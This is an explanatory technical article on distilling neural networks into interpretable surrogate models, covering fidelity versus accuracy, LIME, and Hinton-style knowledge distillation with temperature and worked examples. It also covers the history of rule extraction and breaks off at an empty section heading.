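# Distilling neural networks into interpretable surrogate models for explanation

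## What does it mean to explain a neural network with a second, simpler model?

A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one, often a neural network, so that people can understand the complicated model by reading the simple one. The surrogate may be a decision tree with a dozen branches, a handful of if-then rules, a set of curves or a short equation. Many researchers call this procedure distillation, though the term also refers to training a small network to do the work of a large one.

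A *black box* is a model whose outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow. Here the black box, written $f$, is usually a trained network. A *transparent model* is one that a person can read and follow from input to output. A *surrogate*, written $g$, is a transparent model trained on the outputs of a black box in order to explain it. The surrogate is a *post-hoc explanation* because it is built after the network has been trained and does not change it. An alternative is to avoid the black box and train a transparent model on the original data, which Christoph Molnar calls interpretability by design in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*.

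### Why networks are hard to read and small models are not

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. Anyone who has the network can print out every weight, but the computation is still hard to understand, partly because of its size. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, according to *Methods Overview*, and nobody can follow that many interacting weights.

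Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, explain more specifically why a network's decisions are hard to understand. The layers between input and output, known as hidden layers, hold distributed representations, meaning that whatever the network has picked up about an input appears as a pattern across many units. A person can work out what activates a unit in the first hidden layer and how a unit in the last one affects the output, but in the layers between, both the causes and the effects of a unit's activity are obscure. Studying units one at a time helps little, because the effect of each depends on all the others in its layer. The network also relies on a very large number of weak regularities in its training data, and nothing inside it separates those that hold in the world from accidents of the sample. Frosst and Hinton concluded that it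 "seems wise to abandon the idea" of understanding a network's decisions through its individual hidden units. Sparse autoencoders, which Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, still examine the inside of the network, but they extract concepts as groups of activations instead of studying single units. Surrogate models do not try to interpret the network's internals.

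A decision tree asks a question about the input, uses the answer to choose the next question, and stops at a leaf that holds a prediction. The path from the top to a leaf is therefore a rule, such as "income under 30,000 and two missed payments: refuse". A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first one that applies decides. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results,

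$$g(x)=\beta_0+g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+\dots+g_p(x_p),$$

so a reader can plot the curve for age and see what age contributes, whatever the other inputs are. A brief equation does the same sort of job with a few terms that fit on one line.

Any of these simple models can become too large to understand. A tree three questions deep has at most eight leaves, but one ten questions deep can have 1,024. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) call trees inherently transparent "unless their size is large". Linear models have the same problem. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observed that if hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to a prediction, nobody can grasp why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very short trees and very sparse linear models, if he used it at all. The inputs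 also have to mean something to the reader. Many text classifiers use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words, and readers couldn't make sense of even a three-question tree about those numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore let the explanation use different inputs from the model's own, such as whether a given word is present.

### Building a surrogate

The standard method has four steps before anyone interprets the result, and teaching material from Politecnico di Torino (2024) presents them in roughly this order.

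1. Choose a set of inputs. They can be the network's own training data or new data with a similar distribution.
2. Run the network on each input and record its output, either the class it picks or the probabilities it assigns to all the classes.
3. Fit a transparent model to those recorded outputs. The true labels play no part.
4. Run both models on fresh inputs, ones that the third step did not use, and measure how well they agree.

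Until the fourth step is done, there is little reason to read the tree as a description of the network. The second step makes the method general because it requires only the ability to query the model. The model can be a network, a forest of a thousand trees, or a company's system that outsiders can use only through an interface, without access to its weights. The second step also makes training labels easy to obtain, since the network can label any input. Frosst and Hinton proposed using it to label large sets of unlabelled data, or synthetic data when no unlabelled data are available.

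As an optimisation problem, the third step is

$$\hat g=\underset{g\in\mathcal G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\big[\,\ell\big(f(x),g(x)\big)\,\big]+\lambda\,\Omega(g).$$

Here $\mathcal G$ is the class of candidate transparent models, for example all decision trees on the given inputs. A person picks this class in advance, and if nothing in it behaves like the network, more data will not help. The loss $\ell$ measures how much the two models disagree on one input. It might be 1 when they choose different classes and 0 when they agree, or the squared difference of their probabilities, so that 0.9 against 0.7 gives a loss of 0.04. $\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}$ averages the loss over inputs drawn from a distribution $\mu$; in practice one averages over a finite sample.

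The penalty $\Omega(g)$ measures the size of the surrogate, such as its number of leaves, its depth, or its number of non-zero weights. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement with the network one will accept for a smaller model. Suppose a tree with 4 leaves disagrees with the network on 12% of inputs and a tree with 16 leaves disagrees on 5%, and let $\Omega$ count leaves. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the small tree scores 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16 and the large one scores 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21, so the small tree is preferred. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the scores are 0.124 and 0.066, and the large tree is preferred. Choosing $\lambda$ is a judgment about how much the intended reader can take in, and some methods set a hard limit on size instead.

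The distribution $\mu$ determines which inputs a surrogate uses its few leaves to fit. This matters because a network returns an output for every input of the right format, including inputs that could never occur. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, took five numerical columns from a census dataset, among them age, capital gains and weekly working hours, and generated new records by adding random noise to real ones, a common way of producing inputs for a surrogate. About 73% of the new records broke a physical constraint, for instance by having a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between the columns made almost no difference (73.20% against 72.86%). A surrogate fitted to such records mostly learns how the model behaves on impossible inputs.

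### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs. *Accuracy* is how often a model's outputs match the true answers. For a model that picks classes, the simplest versions are

$$\text{fidelity}=\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[g(x)=f(x)\big],\qquad \text{accuracy of } g=\Pr\big[g(x)=y\big],$$

where $y$ is what really happened; finer measures of fidelity compare probabilities as well as classes.

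Suppose a bank's network predicts whether loan applicants will repay, and an analyst fits a surrogate tree with one split, which predicts repayment if income is at least 30,000. The bank then lends to all ten of its next applicants, and the analyst waits to see who repays.

| Applicant | Income | Network predicts | Tree predicts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | default | default | default |
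| 2 | 21,000 | default | default | repaid |
| 3 | 24,000 | default | default | default |
| 4 | 27,000 | repay | default | repaid |
| 5 | 32,000 | repay | repay | repaid |
| 6 | 36,000 | repay | repay | default |
| 7 | 41,000 | repay | repay | repaid |
| 8 | 48,000 | repay | repay | repaid |
| 9 | 55,000 | repay | repay | repaid |
| 10 | 70,000 | repay | repay | repaid |

The tree agrees with the network on nine applicants out of ten, so its fidelity is 90%. It predicts the outcome correctly for seven, so its accuracy is 70%. The network's own accuracy is 80%. The tree shares two of its three mistakes, on applicants 2 and 6, with the network. This is a success for a surrogate, because anyone who wants to know how the network behaves needs to see the network's errors. If the analyst changed the tree to get applicant 2 right, its accuracy would rise to 80% and its fidelity would fall to 80%.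 Burger points out that a surrogate may faithfully reproduce its target's errors and spurious relationships, so fidelity and accuracy need to be assessed separately.

Fidelity and accuracy are not wholly independent, though. The two models' accuracies can differ only because of inputs on which the models disagree, so the gap between them is at most one minus the fidelity if everything is measured on the same inputs. In the table the gap is ten points, the most that 90% fidelity allows.

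### Global and local surrogates

The choice of $\mu$ also separates global from local surrogates. A *global surrogate* is meant to hold over the whole range of inputs, so $\mu$ covers all of it, while a *local surrogate* is meant to hold only near one input $x_0$, so $\mu$ concentrates there. A boundary that twists across the input space may be nearly straight close to $x_0$, where a very small model can match it. A global surrogate of the same size may, as Yao and colleagues put it, smooth away distinct regimes in the network's behaviour. But a local surrogate covers only one neighbourhood, and Frosst and Hinton objected that every new area of interest needs a new one. Readers also can't safely generalise from it, since a feature that matters a great deal around one applicant may hardly matter across the whole population.

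The best-known local method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. To explain how a classifier handled a document, LIME makes many copies of the document with random words deleted, asks the classifier for its probability on each copy, and gives each copy a weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. It then fits a linear model with a fixed maximum number of words to the weighted results. The model's coefficients serve as the explanation, with a positive coefficient marking a word that raised the probability. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted 21,343 papers citing the original by January 2025 and sorted the known complaints into five groups: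 samples that miss the local boundary, poor fidelity, explanations that users find hard to interpret, results that change from run to run, and slowness. Recent refinements mostly replace the sampling or the linear model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) drew samples directly from the neighbourhood and fitted a piecewise-linear model, cutting the average error by 65% against LIME on five datasets. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) used a tree with soft, trainable splits.

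A local surrogate can match the network less closely near the point it is meant to explain than across the wider neighbourhood. Burger trained a small network on a two-dimensional problem and fitted a local surrogate around each of 50 points close to the network's decision boundary. The squared difference between the two models' probabilities averaged 0.054 over the whole sampled neighbourhood but 0.109 in the innermost zone, right around the points being explained. The overall average was lower because the outer samples were easier to match and more numerous.

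### What people want from a surrogate

Debugging is perhaps the clearest use of a surrogate model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The classifier was a support vector machine, another kind of black box, but LIME treats a network the same way. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Testing on held-out posts didn't reveal the problem, presumably because they had the same headers.

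An auditor often has limited access to a network, perhaps only the right to submit inputs and see outputs, but that is enough to build a surrogate. *Annexe 3*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, lists surrogates as good for diagnosing and improving a model and for helping to expose overfitting and bias. It also warns that they often miss the full extent of non-linear relationships and interactions among many features. A surrogate that shows no overfitting or bias is therefore weak evidence that the network has none. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) adds that such explanations can be manipulated, which matters when the audited party has a stake in the result.

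Scientists hope to learn about the world as well as about the model. Frosst and Hinton trained a network to predict who would win at the board game Connect 4, then used it to help train a decision tree. The tree's top split separated games with pieces along the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre, and they concluded that the game has two sub-types that play out differently. They may well be right, but drawing conclusions about the world from a model requires a separate argument. Molnar notes that reading a model as a description of the data assumes that the model's structure reflects the world. He also notes that several models with similar performance often support different readings.

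A person affected by a decision wants to know the reason for it. In *Explainable Deep Learning*, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) describe the explanation read off a surrogate as a hypothesis about why the network assigned a label, even though a path through a tree looks like the reason itself. The hypothesis is false for applicant 4 in the table, because the tree gives low income as a reason for refusing the loan and the network would have approved it.

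## How does this differ from the distillation of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean?

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, also trained one model on the outputs of another. But their second model was itself a neural network, meant to replace the first and take less computation to run, not to be read by people.

One of the simplest ways to improve almost any learning algorithm is to train many models on the same data and average their predictions. Such a group of models, called an *ensemble*, is slow and takes a lot of computation to run, especially when its members are large networks and it has many users. Training can be much slower than use. One of Google's image classifiers had been training for about six months, whereas a speech recogniser has to respond at once. Hinton and colleagues therefore proposed training a cumbersome model first, with little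 regard to how much computation it needs to run, and then training a small model to imitate it. They called the second stage distillation. Later writers usually call the imitated model the *teacher* and the imitator the *student*. The inputs on which the teacher supplies training targets are the *transfer set*.

Hinton and colleagues suggested thinking of a network's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs rather than its weights. A model with a different architecture and entirely different weights can reproduce that mapping. Explanatory surrogates depend on the same idea, since a network's weights can't be copied into a decision tree.

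### Soft targets and temperature

The last layer of a classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_N$ into probabilities:

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

The constant $T$ is the *temperature*. It is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly over the classes.

Suppose a hospital's network sorts patients into "routine", "soon" and "urgent", and its logits for one patient are 5, 2 and 0. At $T=1$ the exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 156.8. Setting $T=5$ divides the logits by 5, giving 1, 0.4 and 0, so the exponentials are 2.72, 1.49 and 1. At each temperature, dividing each exponential by the sum of all three gives the probabilities.

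| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5 | 0.947 | 0.522 |
| Soon | 2 | 0.047 | 0.286 |
| Urgent | 0 | 0.006 | 0.192 |

The order of the classes stays the same, but "urgent" goes from under 1% to 19%.

A *hard target* is a single label, such as "routine". *Soft targets* are the teacher's full set of class probabilities, which carry more information because they include how likely the teacher considers each wrong answer. For example, a teacher that recognises handwritten digits might look at one image of a 2 and assign $10^{-6}$ to the class "3" but only $10^{-9}$ to "7", and do the reverse for another 2. The student can learn from these probabilities which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. At $T=1$ they are too close to zero to have much effect on the student's training, so distillation raises the temperature to make them larger.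 The student trains at the same high temperature used to produce the teacher's targets, then returns to $T=1$ after training.

### The loss, and why it contains T squared

The transfer set can consist entirely of unlabelled inputs, because the teacher supplies the targets. If the true labels are available, though, Hinton and colleagues found that it helps a good deal to use them as well. The student then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

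$$L=(1-w)\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)},q^{(T)}\big)+w\,H\big(y,q^{(1)}\big).$$

Here $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature $T$, and $y$ gives probability 1 to the true class and 0 to the others. The cross-entropy $H(a,b)=-\sum_i a_i\log b_i$ measures how badly the probabilities $b$ fit the target $a$. The first term trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, and the second trains it to predict the true class at the ordinary temperature of 1. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the second term.

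The factor $T^2$ compensates for a side effect of softening. Training adjusts the student's logits in proportion to the gradient of the loss. If the student's logits are $z_i$ and the teacher's are $v_i$, the gradient of the soft cross-entropy is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i}=\frac1T\,(q_i-p_i).$$

One factor of $1/T$ is in front of the bracket. The other comes from inside it, because a high temperature brings both sets of probabilities close to uniform and therefore close to each other. The gradient therefore shrinks roughly as $1/T^2$. For the patient above, the teacher's logits are 5, 2 and 0. If the student's are 4, 2 and 1, the gradient on the student's first logit is as follows.

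| Temperature | Gradient | Gradient × T² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.103 | −0.103 |
| 5 | −0.0142 | −0.356 |
| 10 | −0.0035 | −0.353 |

Without the correction, raising the temperature from 5 to 10 would cut the teacher's influence relative to the true labels to about a quarter of its previous value. The correction keeps that relative influence nearly constant. It is much less accurate at temperatures between 1 and 5, where the shrinkage doesn't yet closely follow $1/T^2$.

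### Matching logits as the high-temperature limit

Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil had already compressed large ensembles into single small models in 2006, calling it model compression. According to Hinton and colleagues, this method avoided the problem of tiny probabilities by skipping the softmax and training the student to minimise the squared difference between its logits and the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues showed that distillation turns into this method at very high temperatures.

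The argument uses the approximation $e^x\approx 1+x$ for small $x$. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one can first shift each set of logits to sum to zero. When $T$ is large compared with the logits, the exponentials in each softmax then add up to about $N$, the number of classes, and the probabilities are roughly

$$q_i\approx\frac1N\Big(1+\frac{z_i}{T}\Big),\qquad p_i\approx\frac1N\Big(1+\frac{v_i}{T}\Big).$$

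Putting these into the gradient gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i}\approx\frac{1}{NT^2}\,(z_i-v_i).$$

Apart from the constant in front, this is the gradient of $\tfrac12(z_i-v_i)^2$, the squared error between logits. In the patient example the student's logits differ from the teacher's by −1, 0 and 1, so the gradients multiplied by $T^2$ should approach −0.333, 0 and 0.333 as $T$ grows. At $T=10$ the exact values are −0.353, 0.043 and 0.310, already fairly close.

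The temperature therefore partly determines how much weight the student gives to very negative logits, the ones for classes that the teacher all but rules out. Logit matching weights them the same as any other, while training at a lower temperature mostly ignores them. The teacher's own training barely constrains these logits, so they may be noise, but they may also hold useful information. Hinton and colleagues treated this as an empirical question. In their digit experiments, students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8. Students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4, which suggests that a student too small to copy everything does better when it mostly ignores the very negative logits.

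### The 2015 results

The digit experiments used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The teacher was a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units each. Hinton and colleagues trained it with dropout, which randomly switches units off, and with images shifted by up to two pixels. It made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, with 800 units per layer, made 146 errors when trained without dropout or shifted images. It made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20. This closed about nine tenths of the gap between the two networks, although the smaller one was still not trained on shifted images.

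They then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of the errors occurred because the bias for the class "3" was far too low, since that class had never been the right answer in training. Raising the bias by 3.5 reduced the total to 109 errors, with only 14 on threes. The student thus recognised 98.6% of the threes without having been trained on any. It had learned about them from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits. However, they chose the size of the correction using the test set, so the 98.6% shows how much the student had learned but is not a fair estimate of its accuracy on new data.

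For speech recognition, Hinton and colleagues trained ten versions of the acoustic model behind Android voice search, which differed only in their random starting weights. They distilled the average of the ten models' predictions into a single network of the same size as each of the ten.

| System | Frames classified correctly | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 58.9% | 10.9% |
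| Ensemble of ten | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| One distilled network | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The distilled network kept 1.9 of the ensemble's 2.2 points of improvement in frame accuracy with a tenth of the computation at run time. Soft targets also made up for missing data. With 3% of the training set, a network trained on ordinary labels reached 44.5% before overfitting set in, while one trained on soft targets from a model that had seen the full set reached 57.0%.

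Researchers still use the 2015 method more or less unchanged. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) applied the original loss, with its factor of $T^2$, to identifying which kind of particle produced a spray of other particles at the Large Hadron Collider. They paired six teachers with five students at $T=2$, with a weight of 0.7 on the teacher's term. All 30 distilled students had better overall accuracy than the same student trained without a teacher. A student with about 20,000 parameters, distilled from the strongest teacher, outperformed every published model trained from scratch, including some 150 times its size. But a smaller student of another design, with about a thousand parameters, gained nothing from any of the three teachers they tried at that size.

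### Five differences

The 2015 procedure is *distillation for compression*, while fitting a surrogate is *distillation for explanation*. Both query a trained model and fit a second model to its outputs, but they differ in most other respects.

| | For compression | For explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Do the teacher's job at lower cost | Help people understand the teacher |
| Student | Usually another neural network | A transparent model, such as a short decision tree |
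| Model in use afterwards | The student | The teacher |
| Training targets | The teacher's soft targets, often with true labels | The teacher's outputs alone |
| Test of success | Accuracy on new data, and running cost | Fidelity to the teacher, and readability |

A compressed student is usually as hard to understand as its teacher. The distilled speech network had about 85 million parameters and was no easier to understand than the ten networks it replaced. Even very small students are not interpretable by default. Agarwal and colleagues trained students with as few as one to two thousand parameters, and still proposed separate interpretability studies to find out what the students had learned.

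When the student and teacher disagree, who is harmed depends on which model stays in use. If the hospital replaces its network with a compressed student, and the student misjudges a patient the network would have got right, that patient waits too long. If a surrogate tree makes the same mistake, the patient is unaffected because the network still makes the decision, but anyone who relies on the tree to understand the network is misled.

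Neither soft targets nor the number of networks in the teacher separates the two practices. One can fit an explanatory surrogate to the teacher's probabilities as easily as to its chosen classes. The MNIST teacher that Hinton and colleagues distilled in 2015 was a single network, though they remark that one can view dropout as training a huge ensemble with shared weights. In his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) extracted decision trees from ensembles of twenty networks that diagnosed faults in local telephone lines. The ensembles averaged about 10,800 parameters, and the trees had at most 31 internal nodes. His method, TREPAN, needed only the ensemble's outputs, so the number of networks didn't matter.

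The tests of success for compression and explanation can conflict. In the jet-tagging study, all five students of the weakest teacher were more accurate than it was. That is a bonus for compression but would be a defect in a surrogate, since a gap in accuracy means that the two models disagree on some inputs. Craven therefore reported fidelity and accuracy separately. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that even for compression, a retained test score should not be the default evidence of success, since a student can keep the score and lose other things its users need.

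### True labels and the teacher's mistakes

The true-label term in the 2015 loss is useful because the student usually can't match the soft targets exactly, and Hinton and colleagues found that it helps if the student errs toward the right answer. A surrogate's errors should not be biased toward the right answer.

Return to the patient for whom the network's probabilities were 0.947 for "routine", 0.047 for "soon" and 0.006 for "urgent", and suppose the right answer was "soon". At $T=1$ the two cross-entropies combine into one:

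$$(1-w)\,H(p,q)+w\,H(y,q)=H\big((1-w)\,p+w\,y,\;q\big).$$

So the student's target is a blend of the teacher's probabilities and the true label. With $w=0.1$ the blend is 0.852, 0.142 and 0.006. A student that matches this target still predicts "routine", but with less confidence than the teacher. With $w=0.5$ the blend is 0.473, 0.524 and 0.003, and the prediction changes to "soon". The change happens at about $w=0.47$.

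A small weight on the true label is enough to correct the teacher's error when it is a close call. If the teacher had given 0.50 to "routine", 0.45 to "soon" and 0.05 to "urgent", then $w=0.1$ would produce 0.45, 0.505 and 0.045, and the student would classify the patient correctly. Correcting close errors while leaving most confident ones in place seems a sensible compromise for a student that will be used to treat patients.

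Mixing in the true labels makes the tree a worse explanation of the network. Suppose the network classes nearly everyone under 40 as routine, even those with chest pain. A tree fitted only to the network's outputs would have a branch that classes patients under 40 as routine, and a doctor could spot the fault at once. If the analyst mixed in enough of the true labels, the tree might also check for chest pain and class young patients who have it as "soon". It would be a better triage tree, but a doctor reading it would wrongly conclude that the network takes chest pain in young patients into account.

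Compressed students copy their teachers' mistakes in practice, even when the loss includes true labels. Agarwal and colleagues counted the background jets each model wrongly accepted. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained alone. When two teachers disagreed about a jet, the student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did. Distillation still removed many more errors than it added, because the student also copied its teacher on the jets the teacher got right, which were far more numerous.

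In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) see this copying as a safety problem. They trained over 4,000 models on images, audio and text and compared distilled students with control models that had no informative teacher. Where distillation clearly made students more like their teachers, agreement usually rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. For a small language model trained on Shakespeare, the largest increases were about 10 points on wrong answers and just over 2 on right ones. Part of this gap is expected, because two competent models already agree on most inputs that either gets right, which leaves little room for agreement to rise on those inputs.

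Their most direct evidence comes from a teacher trained on text in which they had replaced every "the" with "tha". They then counted completions of "th" on clean prompts. Ordinary models produced "tha" about 106 times and "the" about 665 times, while the teacher produced them 454 and 285 times. Students trained with a weight of 0.9 on the teacher came close to it, at 436 and 344, so a developer who deployed one would also be deploying the teacher's defect.

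### Accurate students that match their teachers poorly

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested whether a student that does well does so by copying its teacher closely. They measured accuracy and fidelity separately. In their main experiments, they left the true labels out of the loss, so the student learned only from the teacher's outputs.

The assumption held in an easy case. They trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on 200 MNIST digits, and it reached about 85% accuracy. An identical student, given enough images labelled by this teacher, agreed with it on over 99% of the test set. The assumption failed for ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The student again had the same architecture as its teacher, so it could in principle have copied it perfectly. But agreement on the test set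 stayed below 80% even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the transfer set. With a small transfer set, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As the set grew, the student agreed with the teacher more often and became less accurate.

When the teacher was an ensemble of three such networks, which was considerably more accurate than a single one, fidelity and accuracy rose together. But with an ensemble of five, even the best of many ways of varying the training images gave only 86% agreement between student and teacher.

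Even 86% may overstate how much the student took from that particular teacher. Two models that are right 75% and 95% of the time must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained more students on an independent teacher and compared them with the original teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

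They traced the problem to the training itself, because the student often failed to match the teacher even on the inputs it trained on. With a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement on the training data was 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The student would have matched the teacher perfectly if it had reached the same weights, but training from a random start did not get it there. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the student began from a mixture of 37.5% the teacher's final weights and the rest random, but not when the teacher's share was 25%. Capacity could not be the main problem, because the student had the same architecture as the teacher, and when the teacher was an ensemble, larger students did hardly any better. More or different transfer data helped only slightly.

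Later work has revised the claim about accuracy more than the claim about fidelity. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied how much data the student had and found that students that gained more agreement with the teacher also gained more accuracy. Copying the teacher seems to account for much of the benefit when data are scarce, though agreement never reached 100%. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compared four teacher-student pairs on the simpler CIFAR-10 images and found roughly the same agreement in every pair, although the accuracy gains differed.

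Students also may not need an informative teacher at all. In one control, Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, which carry no information about the input and only discourage overconfidence. On photographs of house numbers, students trained with these equal probabilities reached 95.7% accuracy, against 95.4% with the real teacher and 95.2% with neither. But on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, students did better with the real teacher, by 70.3% to 68.4%.

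Lanzillotta and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found a much clearer advantage for distillation when training data were scarce. On CIFAR-100 with a tenth of the training data, mixing equal probabilities into the labels added 0.4 points of accuracy, while distillation added 25.5. With all the data, the gains were 0.5 and 2.1 points. Mixing in equal probabilities is therefore a serious alternative to distillation mainly when the student has plenty of labelled examples, and an accuracy gain under those conditions is poor evidence that the student resembles its teacher.

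The effect of temperature on fidelity is less settled. Stanton and colleagues got closer agreement at a temperature of 4 than at 1, while Mason-Williams and colleagues found that agreement fell as they raised the temperature. Mason-Williams and colleagues print the loss without the factor of $T^2$, although they refer to it later. If their experiments omitted the factor too, raising the temperature would also have weakened the teacher's influence relative to the true labels, which could explain some of the difference between the two results.

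Stanton and colleagues named interpretability as one of the reasons to care about fidelity, since a readable student is informative about a large model only if it matches that model. Their diagnosis doesn't carry over directly to decision trees, which are usually fitted by choosing one question at a time rather than by gradient descent. But a tree with a dozen leaves may be unable to match its teacher exactly however it is fitted, whereas a student with the same architecture as its teacher could have done so with the right weights.

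## Why are both procedures called distillation, and how can a reader tell them apart?

Both procedures train one model on the outputs of another. Some of the researchers who had used this method to shrink models later used it to explain them and kept the name. Explanation was the earlier use, though, and was called rule extraction. Computer scientists were fitting readable models to the outputs of neural networks twenty years before Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wrote about distillation.

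### Rule extraction in the 1990s

By the mid-1990s, researchers had many techniques for extracting rules from trained networks. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced a classification of these techniques, which *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) calls the ADT taxonomy. One of its criteria is translucency, meaning how much of the network's interior a technique uses.

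*Decompositional* techniques derive rules from a network's weights. For each hidden and output unit, they find the combinations of inputs that activate it and write those combinations as rules. They then merge these rules into rules for the whole network. In *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, Diederich (2008) attributes the term to a 1994 paper by Craven and Shavlik.

Suppose one unit in a lender's network has three yes-or-no inputs: missed payments (weight 4), high debt (weight 3) and a short employment history (weight 2). The unit becomes active when the weights of the inputs that are present add up to more than 5.5. Missed payments and either one of the other inputs are enough, with a total of 7 or 6, but high debt and a short employment history total only 5. The rule for this unit is therefore "missed payments, and also high debt or a short employment history". Three inputs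 have eight combinations to check, but twenty have over a million. Diederich notes that the basic search is exponential in the number of inputs to a unit, so researchers use heuristics to shorten it.

*Pedagogical* techniques treat the network as a black box and look for rules that connect its inputs directly to its outputs, so they only need to query it. Fitting a surrogate is pedagogical rule extraction under a newer name. Andrews and colleagues added a third class, *eclectic*, for techniques that combine elements of both.

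Craven's TREPAN is pedagogical. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, reported that its trees had high fidelity to their networks. Fidelity was already a standard criterion by then. Andrews and colleagues assessed extracted rules on four counts, which Diederich lists:

- accuracy on examples the rules have not seen before
- fidelity to the network
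- consistency, meaning that rules from different training sessions classify new examples in the same way
- comprehensibility, which they measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

Researchers soon applied the pedagogical approach to other black boxes. Diederich describes it for support vector machines (SVMs) as learning "what the SVM has learned", and his example shows how it can fail. He and his collaborators trained an SVM to detect a particular emotional tone in business news from the Persian Gulf, then used a decision-tree program to learn rules from its classifications of 120 articles. The rules got only 1.7% of those articles wrong. In cross-validation, which tests rules on articles left out of the fitting, the error was 13.3%, and the rules missed nearly every article with the target tone. Only 8 of the 120 articles had that tone, so putting every article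 in the other class would have given an error of 6.7%.

### From readable models to small ones

Another line of work began with ensembles of decision trees or rule sets, which people cannot read as a whole even though they can read each member. *Knowledge Acquisition from Examples Via Multiple Models* (Domingos, 1997) presents CMM, a method for turning an ensemble into one comprehensible model. CMM generates many artificial examples, labels them with the ensemble, adds the original training examples, and runs the rule learner again on the combined set.

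Domingos (1998) tested CMM on 26 datasets with bagging, which trains each member of the ensemble on a different random sample of the data. On average, CMM kept 60% of the accuracy gain from bagging. For example, if a single rule set were 80% accurate and the ensemble 85%, a rule set that kept 60% of the gain would be 83% accurate. CMM's rule sets were typically two to six times as complex as those learned from the original data alone.

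CMM resembles both kinds of distillation. Its student was readable, but Domingos wanted a good model of the data, not a description of the ensemble. This is presumably why he kept the original examples in the training set, much as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean later kept the true labels in their loss. *From Ensemble Methods to Comprehensible Models* (2002) pursued the same goal by selecting a single hypothesis whose accuracy was reasonably close to the combined hypothesis's.

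In their 2006 work on model compression, Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil also had an ensemble label new data for a single model, but they wanted that model to be small and fast, and it no longer had to be readable. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) describes the single model as learning from the ensemble's chosen classes, while Hinton and colleagues describe it as matching logits. Hinton and colleagues generalised the approach in 2015 and named it distillation. The new name didn't refer to size, so it was easier than "compression" to apply to other purposes.

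### How the name spread to explanation

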